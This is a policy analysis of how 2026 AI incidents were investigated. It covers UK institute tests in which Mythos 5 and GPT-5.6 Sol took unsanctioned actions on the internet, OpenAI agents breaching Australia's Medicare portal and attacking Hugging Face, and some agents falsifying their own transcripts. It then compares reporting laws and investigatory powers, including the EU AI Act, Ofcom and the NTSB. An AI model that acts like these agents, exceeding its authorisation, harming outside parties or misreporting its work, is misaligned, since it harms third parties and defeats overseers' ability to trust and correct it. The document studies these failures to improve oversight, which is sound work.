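The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking ability. It tested seven models in a total of 122 runs. To measure the models' maximum ability, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

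The most serious attempt targeted a public software project, and a human maintainer stopped it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes.

The agents had been active for three days before anyone noticed. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. They could have acted sooner with a monitor built to watch the test as it ran, which the institute didn't have.

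Before publishing its account on 4 August, the institute told GitHub, the code-sharing platform where the agents had been active. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had approached. The institute also contacted other affected parties.

It is less clear when the developers heard. The institute said in its post that it was working closely with Anthropic and OpenAI, but didn't say when that began. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), which summarises the institute's technical report, the institute promptly brought in the developers, GitHub, the US institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's cyber coordination centre. This account is second-hand and includes no dates. Because the terms of the institute's testing agreements are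 unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether it owed the developers any notice.

### Transcripts in the institute's hands

METR had to ask OpenAI for every batch of records. But after the July test, the UK institute already had the transcripts, and Anthropic needed access to them.

They settled this by letting a small number of researchers at each organisation read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group worked from versions with sensitive information removed. The two organisations discussed their findings as they worked, and each published its own analysis. In November, the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), in which it tried to explain why the model had acted as it did.

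Their access was better than METR's in one important way: they could still run the model responsible for most of the incident. They put Mythos 5 back into a simulation of the original situation and added up to 16 facts indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Given all 16, it carried on in all 25 runs, even though it usually answered correctly when asked directly whether this would harm someone. They could not have learned from the transcripts alone that the model would carry on even when it had better information.

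The developer's help still mattered. The researchers used the full written reasoning of every model they analysed. An illustration from the August technical report, which Willison (2026) describes on his software blog, had included only a summary of Mythos 5's reasoning. The institute probably needed Anthropic's agreement to use the full version.

Anthropic's cooperation did not extend to the training records. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they call their evidence "relatively indirect" because they lacked information about the training process. They could not confirm the cause even with the transcripts, the model and a willing developer. An agreement that covered transcripts and staff but not training records could leave future investigators with the same gap in their evidence.

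They also used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results. This is a milder form of the problem METR had when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to study an attack Sol had taken part in. Opus 5 came from the same company as the model under investigation, but it had no role in the July incident.

### Can an institute investigate itself?

The institute could explain what the models did at least as well as any outsider, but it was less well placed to judge its own decisions. In its post, it admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also admitted that some runs had the wrong instructions, which made the task look impossible by legitimate means. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the technical report lists five possible contributing factors, several of which were the institute's own choices.

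These admissions are candid, but the post doesn't explain who should have reconsidered the risk or whether anyone on the staff had objected to it, both of which an outside investigator would want to know.

The November investigation covers only the models' part in the failure, so it doesn't fill that gap. The institute described its security improvements in a separate October post. The institute decided what to examine both times, just as OpenAI had set the limits of METR's inquiry.

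The institute recognised that it needed an outsider, and on 4 August it said it intended to have METR review the incident but was still working out the scope. In November, more than three months after the incident, it was sharing the transcripts with METR. OpenAI had admitted outsiders much more quickly. It linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, and nine days later METR's team was reading transcripts on OpenAI's premises. The institute's staff were busy repairing their systems, and METR was busy too, but agreeing terms in advance would have removed one cause of delay.

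Anthropic's agreement with METR shows what such terms could look like. It covers three separate incidents, disclosed by Anthropic on 30 July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during misconfigured tests. Anthropic says METR has an extendable eight weeks and may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. At OpenAI, METR had six days and was limited to a fixed range of dates.

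The institute was more open than the companies. It published a technical report within a week of discovering the incident, while OpenAI took more than five weeks after 20 July. It also published the exact instructions it had given the agents, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done, as the security expert Schneier pointed out. He read the instructions and concluded that the models had found loopholes rather than broken rules. Willison thought the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled filters. Both put more of the responsibility on the test than the institute's summary does, and they could make that argument because the institute had published the evidence.

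Publishing evidence partly makes up for a lack of independence, but readers can't ask for a document they don't know about. Britain has no other civilian office with the skills to check the institute's work. The US institute could check it under the two institutes' existing partnership, but the White House might then decide whether anyone saw the result.

### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

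The incident also gave Anthropic a reason to set rules for the people who test its models. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. It had since resumed them, and had asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

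- Run the test in a sealed environment, by default with no internet access.
- Check beforehand that the agent can't escape and that the task is solvable.
- State in every prompt what the agent may and may not do.
- Monitor the agent continuously and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

As worded, this request covers the UK institute. The practices are sensible, and the institute had already drawn similar lessons. The practices could still hinder an investigation. To reproduce the July failure, for example, investigators would have to leave out the explicit limits that the third practice requires, because the original prompt didn't have them. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluators to determine whether unsafe runs can be reliably detected and stopped. That would give the company a say in how investigators tested its model.

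A safety rule for routine tests need not apply to an accident inquiry, as long as the inquiry has equivalent protection. Järviniemi and colleagues avoided the conflict by running their experiments in simulations without internet access.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model got into the Medicare portal during an evaluation and accessed non-public statistics. OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records or sensitive data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learned of this in August and notified the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address.

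OpenAI took 84 days to tell anyone in Australia about the breach. It took 44 to 74 days to notice the breach, depending on which day in August it did so, and another 10 to 40 days to tell anyone there. Noticing probably took longer than telling. OpenAI found the breach during a review of its training incidents, which it began because of the attack on Hugging Face, and it might not have looked otherwise.

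METR could not have found the breach either, because the period it was allowed to examine began on 26 June, eight days too late. OpenAI had agreed on those dates in July, before it knew about the Medicare breach, so there is no reason to suspect that it chose them to hide the breach. But a short period can exclude a serious event that nobody has discovered yet.

The Australian public had to wait longer still. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breaches in late September, about two weeks after the email.

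### The hearing on 6 October

Parliament's joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear, and the company sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites.

Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. That reason has some merit, since a vague warning can waste an agency's time or cause needless alarm, but Services Australia, which runs Medicare, needed only a date and the portal's name to start checking its records. Kwon conceded that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without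 OpenAI's email.

The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future and keep them informed. The company was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would add monitoring during training. It had already informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

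The hearing produced an explanation and several promises. Information Age does not mention any handover of transcripts, which investigators would need to learn why the agent had entered the portal and whether it recognised that this was a government system. Services Australia's logs could show at most which files the agent had opened and when. The government had set up a task force to investigate the breaches and was considering whether they broke Australian law.

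Information Age also doesn't mention any agreement that required OpenAI to warn Australia. Anthropic, which signed a memorandum of understanding with the Australian government in April 2026, gave evidence at the same hearing. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company would already notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Breaking a promise made to a parliamentary committee would embarrass a company, but it could change its policy without anyone's consent.

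Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents. They also wanted changes to Australian copyright law that would make it easier to train models there, so the government was in a good position to ask for further incident terms in return. The country's main cybersecurity agencies favoured local training too, partly to gain "access and influence" over leading systems. Writers, musicians and other rights holders would have borne part of the cost of such a deal. They said the existing law was adequate and wanted the companies to pay for their work.

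### What a duty to give notice would have changed

If OpenAI had been obliged to tell Australia within three days of learning about the breach, the notice would have arrived between 4 August and 3 September, 7 to 37 days earlier than the email did. If Services Australia deleted its access logs after 60 days, the record of 18 June would have disappeared on 17 August. The notice would have saved that record if it arrived on 4 August, but not if it arrived on 3 September.

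A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not make a company discover an incident any sooner. It could even discourage the company from looking, since it has to report only what it finds. For Medicare, a duty to search would have been more useful. If OpenAI had been required to review its other tests promptly after any serious incident, the warning signs it saw in its agents in spring might have led it to the portal much sooner.

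The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. With a named contact in the Australian government, OpenAI would not have needed a public email address. Even a notice term with another country might have helped, because the UK institute had signed an information-sharing memorandum with its Australian counterpart in May. If OpenAI had been required to tell the UK institute in August, the institute could have passed the warning on, provided its confidentiality terms with OpenAI allowed it.

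In the British case, the duty would have fallen on the institute, which seems to have acted quickly without one. A duty would mainly have put the date of notice on record. Anthropic disclosed its own three incidents on 30 July, two days after the institute discovered the failure in its test, and the public can't tell whether Anthropic knew about that failure by then. Prompt notice matters because the developer can ask other testers, who may be using the same model under similar conditions, to stop.

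Disclosure also leads other companies to search their own records. Anthropic says it found its three incidents after OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack prompted it to investigate. The same attack led OpenAI to discover the Medicare breach. A rule that kept every notice confidential between one company and one government would lose much of this benefit.

None of these duties would have let the Australian government check what it was told. Kwon said OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. Orr said Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "and we have looked". Only the companies could search the records behind those statements. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models help review about 50 petabytes of data. The US institute's annual budget would cover less than 20 days of that spending.

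## What the law can compel when an agreement is silent

Some public bodies can order a company to open its records, whatever the company has agreed with an institute. Several used those powers on AI companies in 2026. In the clearest case involving a deployed model, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating sexualised images that people made on the social network X with Grok, a chatbot from xAI.

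### Ofcom's investigation of X

In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and tell it to undress that person. The results included at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. X answered in time, but on 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to remove such content quickly. By 15 January, X said it had taken steps to stop Grok's account from creating intimate images of people.

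Under a testing partnership, the matter might have ended with that repair, but Ofcom continued its investigation. It sent X legally binding requests for information the week after opening the case, and sent more later.

Section 100 of the Act gives Ofcom most of what an AI investigator would want. According to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026), Ofcom can demand information a company holds and make it generate information it has never collected. With at least seven days' notice, it can require some providers to let an official watch their systems and algorithms at work, remotely and in real time. It can also send a notice to anyone it believes has relevant information, which could include a supplier such as xAI. A company that ignores a notice risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and a senior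 manager it has named as responsible could face criminal charges.

Ofcom can't demand legally privileged material. That exception could matter after an AI failure if forensic experts were assisting the company's lawyers, as CrowdStrike was at OpenAI.

X, Meta and TikTok went to court over a different set of notices, which asked for figures on content moderation. X said answering would cost it millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*. The High Court ruled against the companies on 30 October. It held that Ofcom decides what information it needs, as long as the decision is rational, and that a company complaining about the burden must prove the extra cost. A developer that received a similar notice about a failed model would probably struggle to challenge it in court.

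A developer outside Britain might find it easier to ignore an information notice from Ofcom. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for two breaches of its duty to comply with such notices, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, so 4chan could owe at most £26,000 under that decision. X, which has far more to lose in Britain, has answered Ofcom.

Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had made no finding against X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), in its 14 October update, describes one concrete result, which had little to do with the reports about Grok. Ofcom had noticed that accounts with no proof of age could, in certain circumstances, see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them, and X fixed the fault when told. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case, without a finding, to concentrate on illegal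 content. If the evidence supports a breach, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision.

Ofcom's procedure is far slower than METR's 28-day inquiry at OpenAI because it could end in a very large fine, and X is entitled to defend itself. But its findings become less useful to others running similar models the longer it takes.

### The question Ofcom is asking

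Ofcom has to determine whether X met its duties as a platform, which it could do without establishing why Grok complied with a request to undress a child. The cause might lie in the model's training, a missing filter, or a manager's decision to release the feature early. Vergnolle points to staffing. According to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An investigator looking for the cause would want to interview them, but Ofcom might only need to know what risk assessment X had written.

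Under the Act, Ofcom's powers over Grok also depend on which app the user opens, even if the same model makes the same picture of the same person. The Act covers a chatbot only if users can share its output with one another, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it can generate pornography. Ofcom said in February that it therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service, and that it wasn't investigating xAI. It was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

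The government has since taken powers to close that gap. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told MPs that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is examining how xAI developed Grok as well as how X deployed it. The ICO may learn more about the cause than Ofcom, though its focus is the use of personal data.

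There is no public sign that the UK institute took part in Ofcom's investigation. Ofcom named the Information Commissioner's Office, but not the institute, as a body it was working with. When an MP asked whether the institute had assessed Grok before launch, Kanishka Narayan replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on which models it tested (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026). A month later, he declined to say which models the institute could access, citing commercial and security sensitivities.

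In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts and devices that Ofcom controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Such tests show what an ordinary user can make the model do. The institute's staff could have helped work out why the model behaves that way, but the government has published no arrangement for lending them to a regulator.

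### What developers must report, and to whom

Ofcom acted on widespread reports of the Grok images. Several laws now require developers to tell the authorities about serious incidents themselves.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for any of the incidents of 2026.

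| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or a serious cybersecurity breach | Death or injury caused by loss of control or by tampering with or theft of the model's weights; catastrophic harm; or deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | Close to California's |
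| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Internal models | Disputed | Covered | Covered |

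The EU deadlines that are set in days come from a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

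The American reporting triggers are narrow. The PocketOS deletion injured nobody, so it would not count as a reportable incident in California or New York. The Grok images probably wouldn't either. Even the hypothetical pharmacy model that put patients in hospital might not count, because its developer could argue that the model had performed badly but no one had lost control of it. Under the EU's code, serious harm to patients' health would normally require a report within fifteen days.

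OpenAI's agents caused no known injury when they attacked Hugging Face, so the only trigger in California's SB 53 that might apply is deception. Some of the agents had falsified their own transcripts. The Act excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. The deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is a harder condition to meet. The Act defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly have argued that the deception showed no such increase, which may be why Arnold and Llerena thought the state laws arguably did not cover the episode.

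An incident report in California only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The public can't obtain the report under the state's public records law, although the state's emergency office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which might reveal a problem before it causes harm. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million.

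The EU's code is much more demanding. Signatories are expected to report the chain of events and analyze the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed, with a final report due within 60 days of resolving the incident. An honest report could answer many of an investigator's questions, but the company under suspicion writes it and the AI Office receives it in confidence.

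Illinois has gone further on routine checks by requiring outside audits of developers. But an auditor who reviews a company's safety practices may never look at the run that went wrong.

None of these reporting duties entitles the authorities to a complete set of transcripts. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require that, after incidents, companies publish agents' transcripts and the instructions engineers gave the agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. This would help outsiders check a company's explanation, but publishing customers' conversations would be harder to justify.

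### What American authorities can demand

American authorities mostly rely on older laws for anything beyond a notice. Attorneys general from fifteen states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents weeks before Alabama's subpoena. California's lawsuit could eventually bring sworn testimony from OpenAI's engineers, since each side in a civil case can question the other's witnesses before trial. But that testimony may take years, and courts often let companies keep sensitive evidence sealed.

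At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission has the broadest civil powers likely to apply. It could use two main tools in its 2026 probe of the leading developers. Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, it can order companies to answer detailed questions about their business without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they tested chatbots that act as companions. If it suspects a breach of the law, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires documents, written answers or testimony under oath. If a company refuses, the commission must go to court to enforce the demand.

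With such a demand, the commission could question the on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue in June, to find out whether the company had treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Some of the experts in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) think unauthorised hacking by agents could qualify. But the theft of another company's code is an awkward fit, and a chatbot that harmed its users would be an easier case.

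The commission's cases also tend to end in settlements, often with the company admitting nothing. The public usually sees a complaint and a list of promises. The complaint may describe what went wrong, but nobody has tested the description at trial, and the law bars the commission from publishing trade secrets.

Prosecutors have stronger tools, including search warrants and grand juries, but they need a plausible crime. The obvious candidate is a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Prosecutors would have to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told the agents to attack outside organisations. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI,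 replied that after several such incidents a developer can no longer claim not to know what its agents can do.

Kajunju's argument becomes more persuasive with each incident but is still untested. Even if a prosecutor accepted it, the public might learn little, because grand jury proceedings are secret and an investigation can close without charges.

Congress can make information public more easily. A committee can subpoena records and witnesses, question the witnesses in public and publish whatever it finds. A subpoena normally needs the support of the committee's chair or majority, so Khanna and the group led by Gillibrand, all Democrats in a Republican Congress, could only send letters. If a company defies a subpoena, the committee has to bring a civil case or rely on the Justice Department to prosecute, and either can outlast the inquiry.

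Hearings are also poorly suited to working out why a model failed. At a Senate hearing around the end of September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the accounts of the July attack would make them read like an indictment with a confession. This was an effective point about responsibility, but it relied on reports that were already public. To add to those reports, a committee would need its own technical staff, months of access to transcripts, and somewhere to run the model.

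### The White House accord

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord gives investigators no new power. An agency needs authority from Congress to compel a company to produce records, and the president can't create that authority by signing a statement with the company.

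An external auditor might still see useful material. But the auditor would presumably work for the company, report to its board and check its controls, so the government could learn about a failure only if the company chose to share the auditor's report.

The accord might help the Federal Trade Commission indirectly. A company that falsely told its customers it was following the accord could face a claim of deception, which the commission would investigate with its existing powers.

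### The EU's stronger powers

American AI laws require developers to report an incident, and a regulator or prosecutor may later obtain documents and testimony for a liability case. These laws seldom require the developer to provide an engineer to help interpret the logs, a working copy of the model or a public explanation of the cause. The EU AI Act is the strongest exception because it lets the Commission examine the model itself.

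OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their incidents by 31 July, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

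Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, revealed in October that the EU AI Office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The office sent the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it thought the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. When OpenAI's voluntary account left gaps, the Commission had a legal procedure for asking again, which is an advantage over the institutes' agreements.

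The Commission hasn't disclosed whether OpenAI and Anthropic received a simple request or a formal decision, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Mondaq describes requests to model providers as binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of global turnover for ignoring them. But the first batch was titled "Simple request for information", as Mätzler points out, and the Commission distinguishes a simple request from a formal decision.

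Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said the rules don't apply during the test but do apply once the model escapes and affects the EU market. That makes practical sense, since an escaped model can do as much damage as one on sale. But it is a broad reading of the exemption, and a company facing a large fine would have a strong incentive to challenge it.

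The Commission might have two narrower routes. A few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, so if OpenAI sells it in Europe, the Commission could ask about Sol's part in the attack. Under guidelines from 2025, the Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. If OpenAI built its internal model from the same training run as a product, the exemption might not protect it. Neither argument would help if the only model involved were unrelated to anything on the market.

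The Commission has much stronger powers over a deployed model. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the answers to its requests are inadequate, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. With sufficient access, the experts could try to reproduce a failure, which METR couldn't do with OpenAI's internal model.

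According to Mondaq, Article 75a of the Act lets the AI Office interview people, including staff, and inspect company premises when it investigates certain AI systems (finished products, as opposed to the models inside them). These include systems whose maker also built the underlying model, so ChatGPT would qualify but Cursor running on Claude would not. After a failure like the PocketOS deletion, the Commission could evaluate Claude under Article 92, while national authorities would normally supervise Cursor.

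So the general claim is wrong about working access in Europe, and partly wrong about engineers. The Commission has not yet shown how far it can use these powers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September it was still building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. By mid-October, it had publicly gone no further in the agent cases than requesting information. Many of the engineers it would want to interview work in California, where it can't simply inspect an office. It would have to rely on the company's wish to keep selling in Europe, backed by the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model.

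The claim still holds for a public finding of cause. An Article 92 evaluation is meant to establish whether the provider has complied with the Act or whether the model poses a systemic risk. The Commission may publicise corrective measures, but it doesn't have to explain publicly why a model failed. It must also protect trade secrets in anything it publishes. A company could therefore be fined for a poor risk assessment without other developers learning about the flaw in its model's training.

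The UK and US institutes can't use the EU's powers. If the same chatbot harmed people in London, Brussels and New York, the AI Office could demand access to the model, but the two institutes would have to ask the developer for it. The Commission might share what it learned, but its confidentiality rules could limit how much.

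## Company staff in air accident investigations

After an air crash in the United States, investigators can order the manufacturer to hand over its records, and they also have some of its engineers work on the investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, calls this arrangement the party system. Heidy Khlaaf pointed to aviation when she criticised the limits on METR's access to OpenAI.

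The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) depends on outside help. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, about 400 employees handle about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus another 500 accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. The procedures for outside help are in part 831 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), which the Board rewrote in 2017, and in a statement that company representatives sign.

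### Who may take part

If an engine breaks apart in flight and damages the wing, the investigator-in-charge, the Board employee who runs the case, might invite the airline, the aircraft manufacturer and the engine maker to become parties. Under section 831.11, a party's employees, functions, activities or products must have played some part in the accident, and the party must have qualified technical staff to lend. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, has a right to take part. According to more recent NTSB guidance, a company that the Board leaves out cannot appeal.

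No representative may hold a legal post or also represent claimants or insurers. The guidance attached to the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, the statement that representatives sign, generally excludes executives without technical expertise, and excludes outside consultants in all but extremely rare cases.

Where practicable, a company must choose people who had no direct part in the accident. The mechanic who last inspected the engine would normally be a witness, while a colleague who knows the inspection procedure could join the team. The same distinction would have been useful at OpenAI, where the on-call staff who let the test continue in June would have been witnesses and an engineer from another team could have helped the investigators navigate the logs.

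A witness may bring one representative to an interview. The representative can be a lawyer but may not add to the testimony or argue for the witness's employer, and the investigator can remove a representative who does either. The older rule gave witnesses a right to legal representation without these limits.

### Work under the Board's direction

Representatives who sign the statement accept that they are taking part to give technical help and must follow the Board's directions. They also certify that they are not taking part to prepare for litigation. No party may withhold information that is in any way relevant to the investigation.

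The investigator-in-charge then sorts people into groups. In the engine case, one group might examine the broken parts and another the maintenance records, each under a Board employee. Company members must report what they find to that employee immediately. When the field work ends, everyone in the group signs its notes, and members write any objections beside the passages they dispute. The Board employee later turns the notes into a factual report. Members can comment on the draft, but their agreement isn't required.

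A company that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must tell the investigator-in-charge what the review covers and supply the findings. It must identify any legally privileged material when it submits them. Under a similar rule, METR's team would have received the findings of OpenAI's internal inquiry and could have asked why the company's account of falsified logs differed from their own. The rule might also have covered some of CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI's lawyers.

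The companies work alongside the Board only while it is gathering facts. The Board's staff then analyse those facts on their own, and only the Board determines the probable cause. Each party may send written findings, a proposed cause and safety recommendations to the Board by a set date, with copies to the other parties. The engine maker could argue in its submission that the airline had skipped an inspection, but it couldn't take part when the staff assessed that claim.

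OpenAI had more influence over METR's report than a company has over the Board's, because it could comment on drafts of the analysis. Under the Board's rules, a company makes its comments on the analysis in a submission that its rivals can read.

### Publicity and trade secrets

Parties may not release what they learn in an investigation until the Board has released it, unless the investigator-in-charge approves. They can pass information to colleagues who need it to fix a safety problem, but must tell the investigator-in-charge about a planned improvement before making it. Notices to customers also need approval. Parties may not comment publicly on possible causes until the Board adopts its final report.

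This gives the Board considerable control over the public account. It can stop a company from spreading a convenient explanation, but a careful company may also have to stay silent while others speculate. Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* notes that a finding of probable cause may take years.

Companies must mark confidential business information on every page that contains it. The Board can still publish marked information if that is necessary to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or its statement of probable cause. It must first let the company comment and, if it decides to publish, give at least ten days' notice.

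Congress gave the Board its authority to publish trade secrets by statute, and NIST has no such power under its consortium contract. Under a rule like the Board's, NIST could publish the flaw in a developer's safety filter even if the flaw were itself a trade secret, because it would be the cause of the accident.

### The powers behind the signature

A company can decline to be a party but would still have to produce its evidence. The Board can issue subpoenas for testimony and documents and ask a federal court to enforce them. Its investigators can enter the accident site, copy or take records, and question anyone with relevant knowledge. They alone decide how and when to test the evidence. Except in some suspected criminal cases, the Board's investigation has priority over those of other federal agencies.

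Companies have good reason to join an investigation as parties, because their engineers see what other parties contribute and find out early whether the rest of a fleet might have the same fault. The Board can suspend or revoke party status if a company withholds information, ignores instructions or disrupts the investigation. The company would then have to keep producing evidence without seeing much of what the investigators learned from it.

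Federal law also reduces the legal risk of helping. Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a Board report on an accident in a civil action for damages arising from a matter in the report. The rule goes back at least to the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. If the Board concludes that the engine maker used defective metal, a passenger's lawyers can't read that conclusion to a jury and have to prove the defect with other evidence.

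This protection is limited. According to the Daily Journal, courts apply it to the Board's own reports but not to investigators' factual reports, so plaintiffs can still use much of the underlying evidence. Company representatives also promise that, once the Board lifts its restrictions, they won't claim privilege in accident lawsuits over records they received through the investigation. The protection applies only in a "civil action for damages", which doesn't include a prosecution.

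Cockpit voice recordings get separate protection. A court can order their release in a lawsuit only if the judge has examined the material privately and decided that a party needs it for a fair trial. The judge must then restrict who may see or hear it. A similar rule might suit an AI model's written reasoning, which can contain details about users and which developers have commercial reasons to keep private.

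### Boeing and the door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 at Portland, Oregon. Boeing signed the party statement two days later. In March the Board reminded the company in writing to protect investigative information.

On 25 June Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice president for quality, discussed the accident at a press briefing without the Board's consent. She gave unpublished details of the investigation and speculated about possible causes. After the Board asked about the briefing, Boeing supplied a transcript.

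Two days after the briefing, NTSB (2024) complained to Boeing's chief executive that some of what Lund had said was either inaccurate or unknown to investigators. If Boeing had told journalists something true that it hadn't told the Board, it had broken the more important of its two promises. The letter also objected to a remark by Boeing's chief engineer about a separate investigation into an unusual rolling motion on another 737 MAX. He had said that design and manufacturing had nothing to do with it, although investigators had not ruled out either.

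The Board considered removing Boeing as a party but chose a lesser penalty.

| What Boeing lost | What Boeing still had to do |
|---|---|
| Access to the information the Board produced as it built the factual record | Follow the regulation and the signed agreement, including the ban on withholding information |
| Party status at the investigative hearing in August | Send witnesses to the hearing under subpoena |
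| The chance to question other participants there | Produce any relevant records the Board subpoenaed, and protect investigative information from release |

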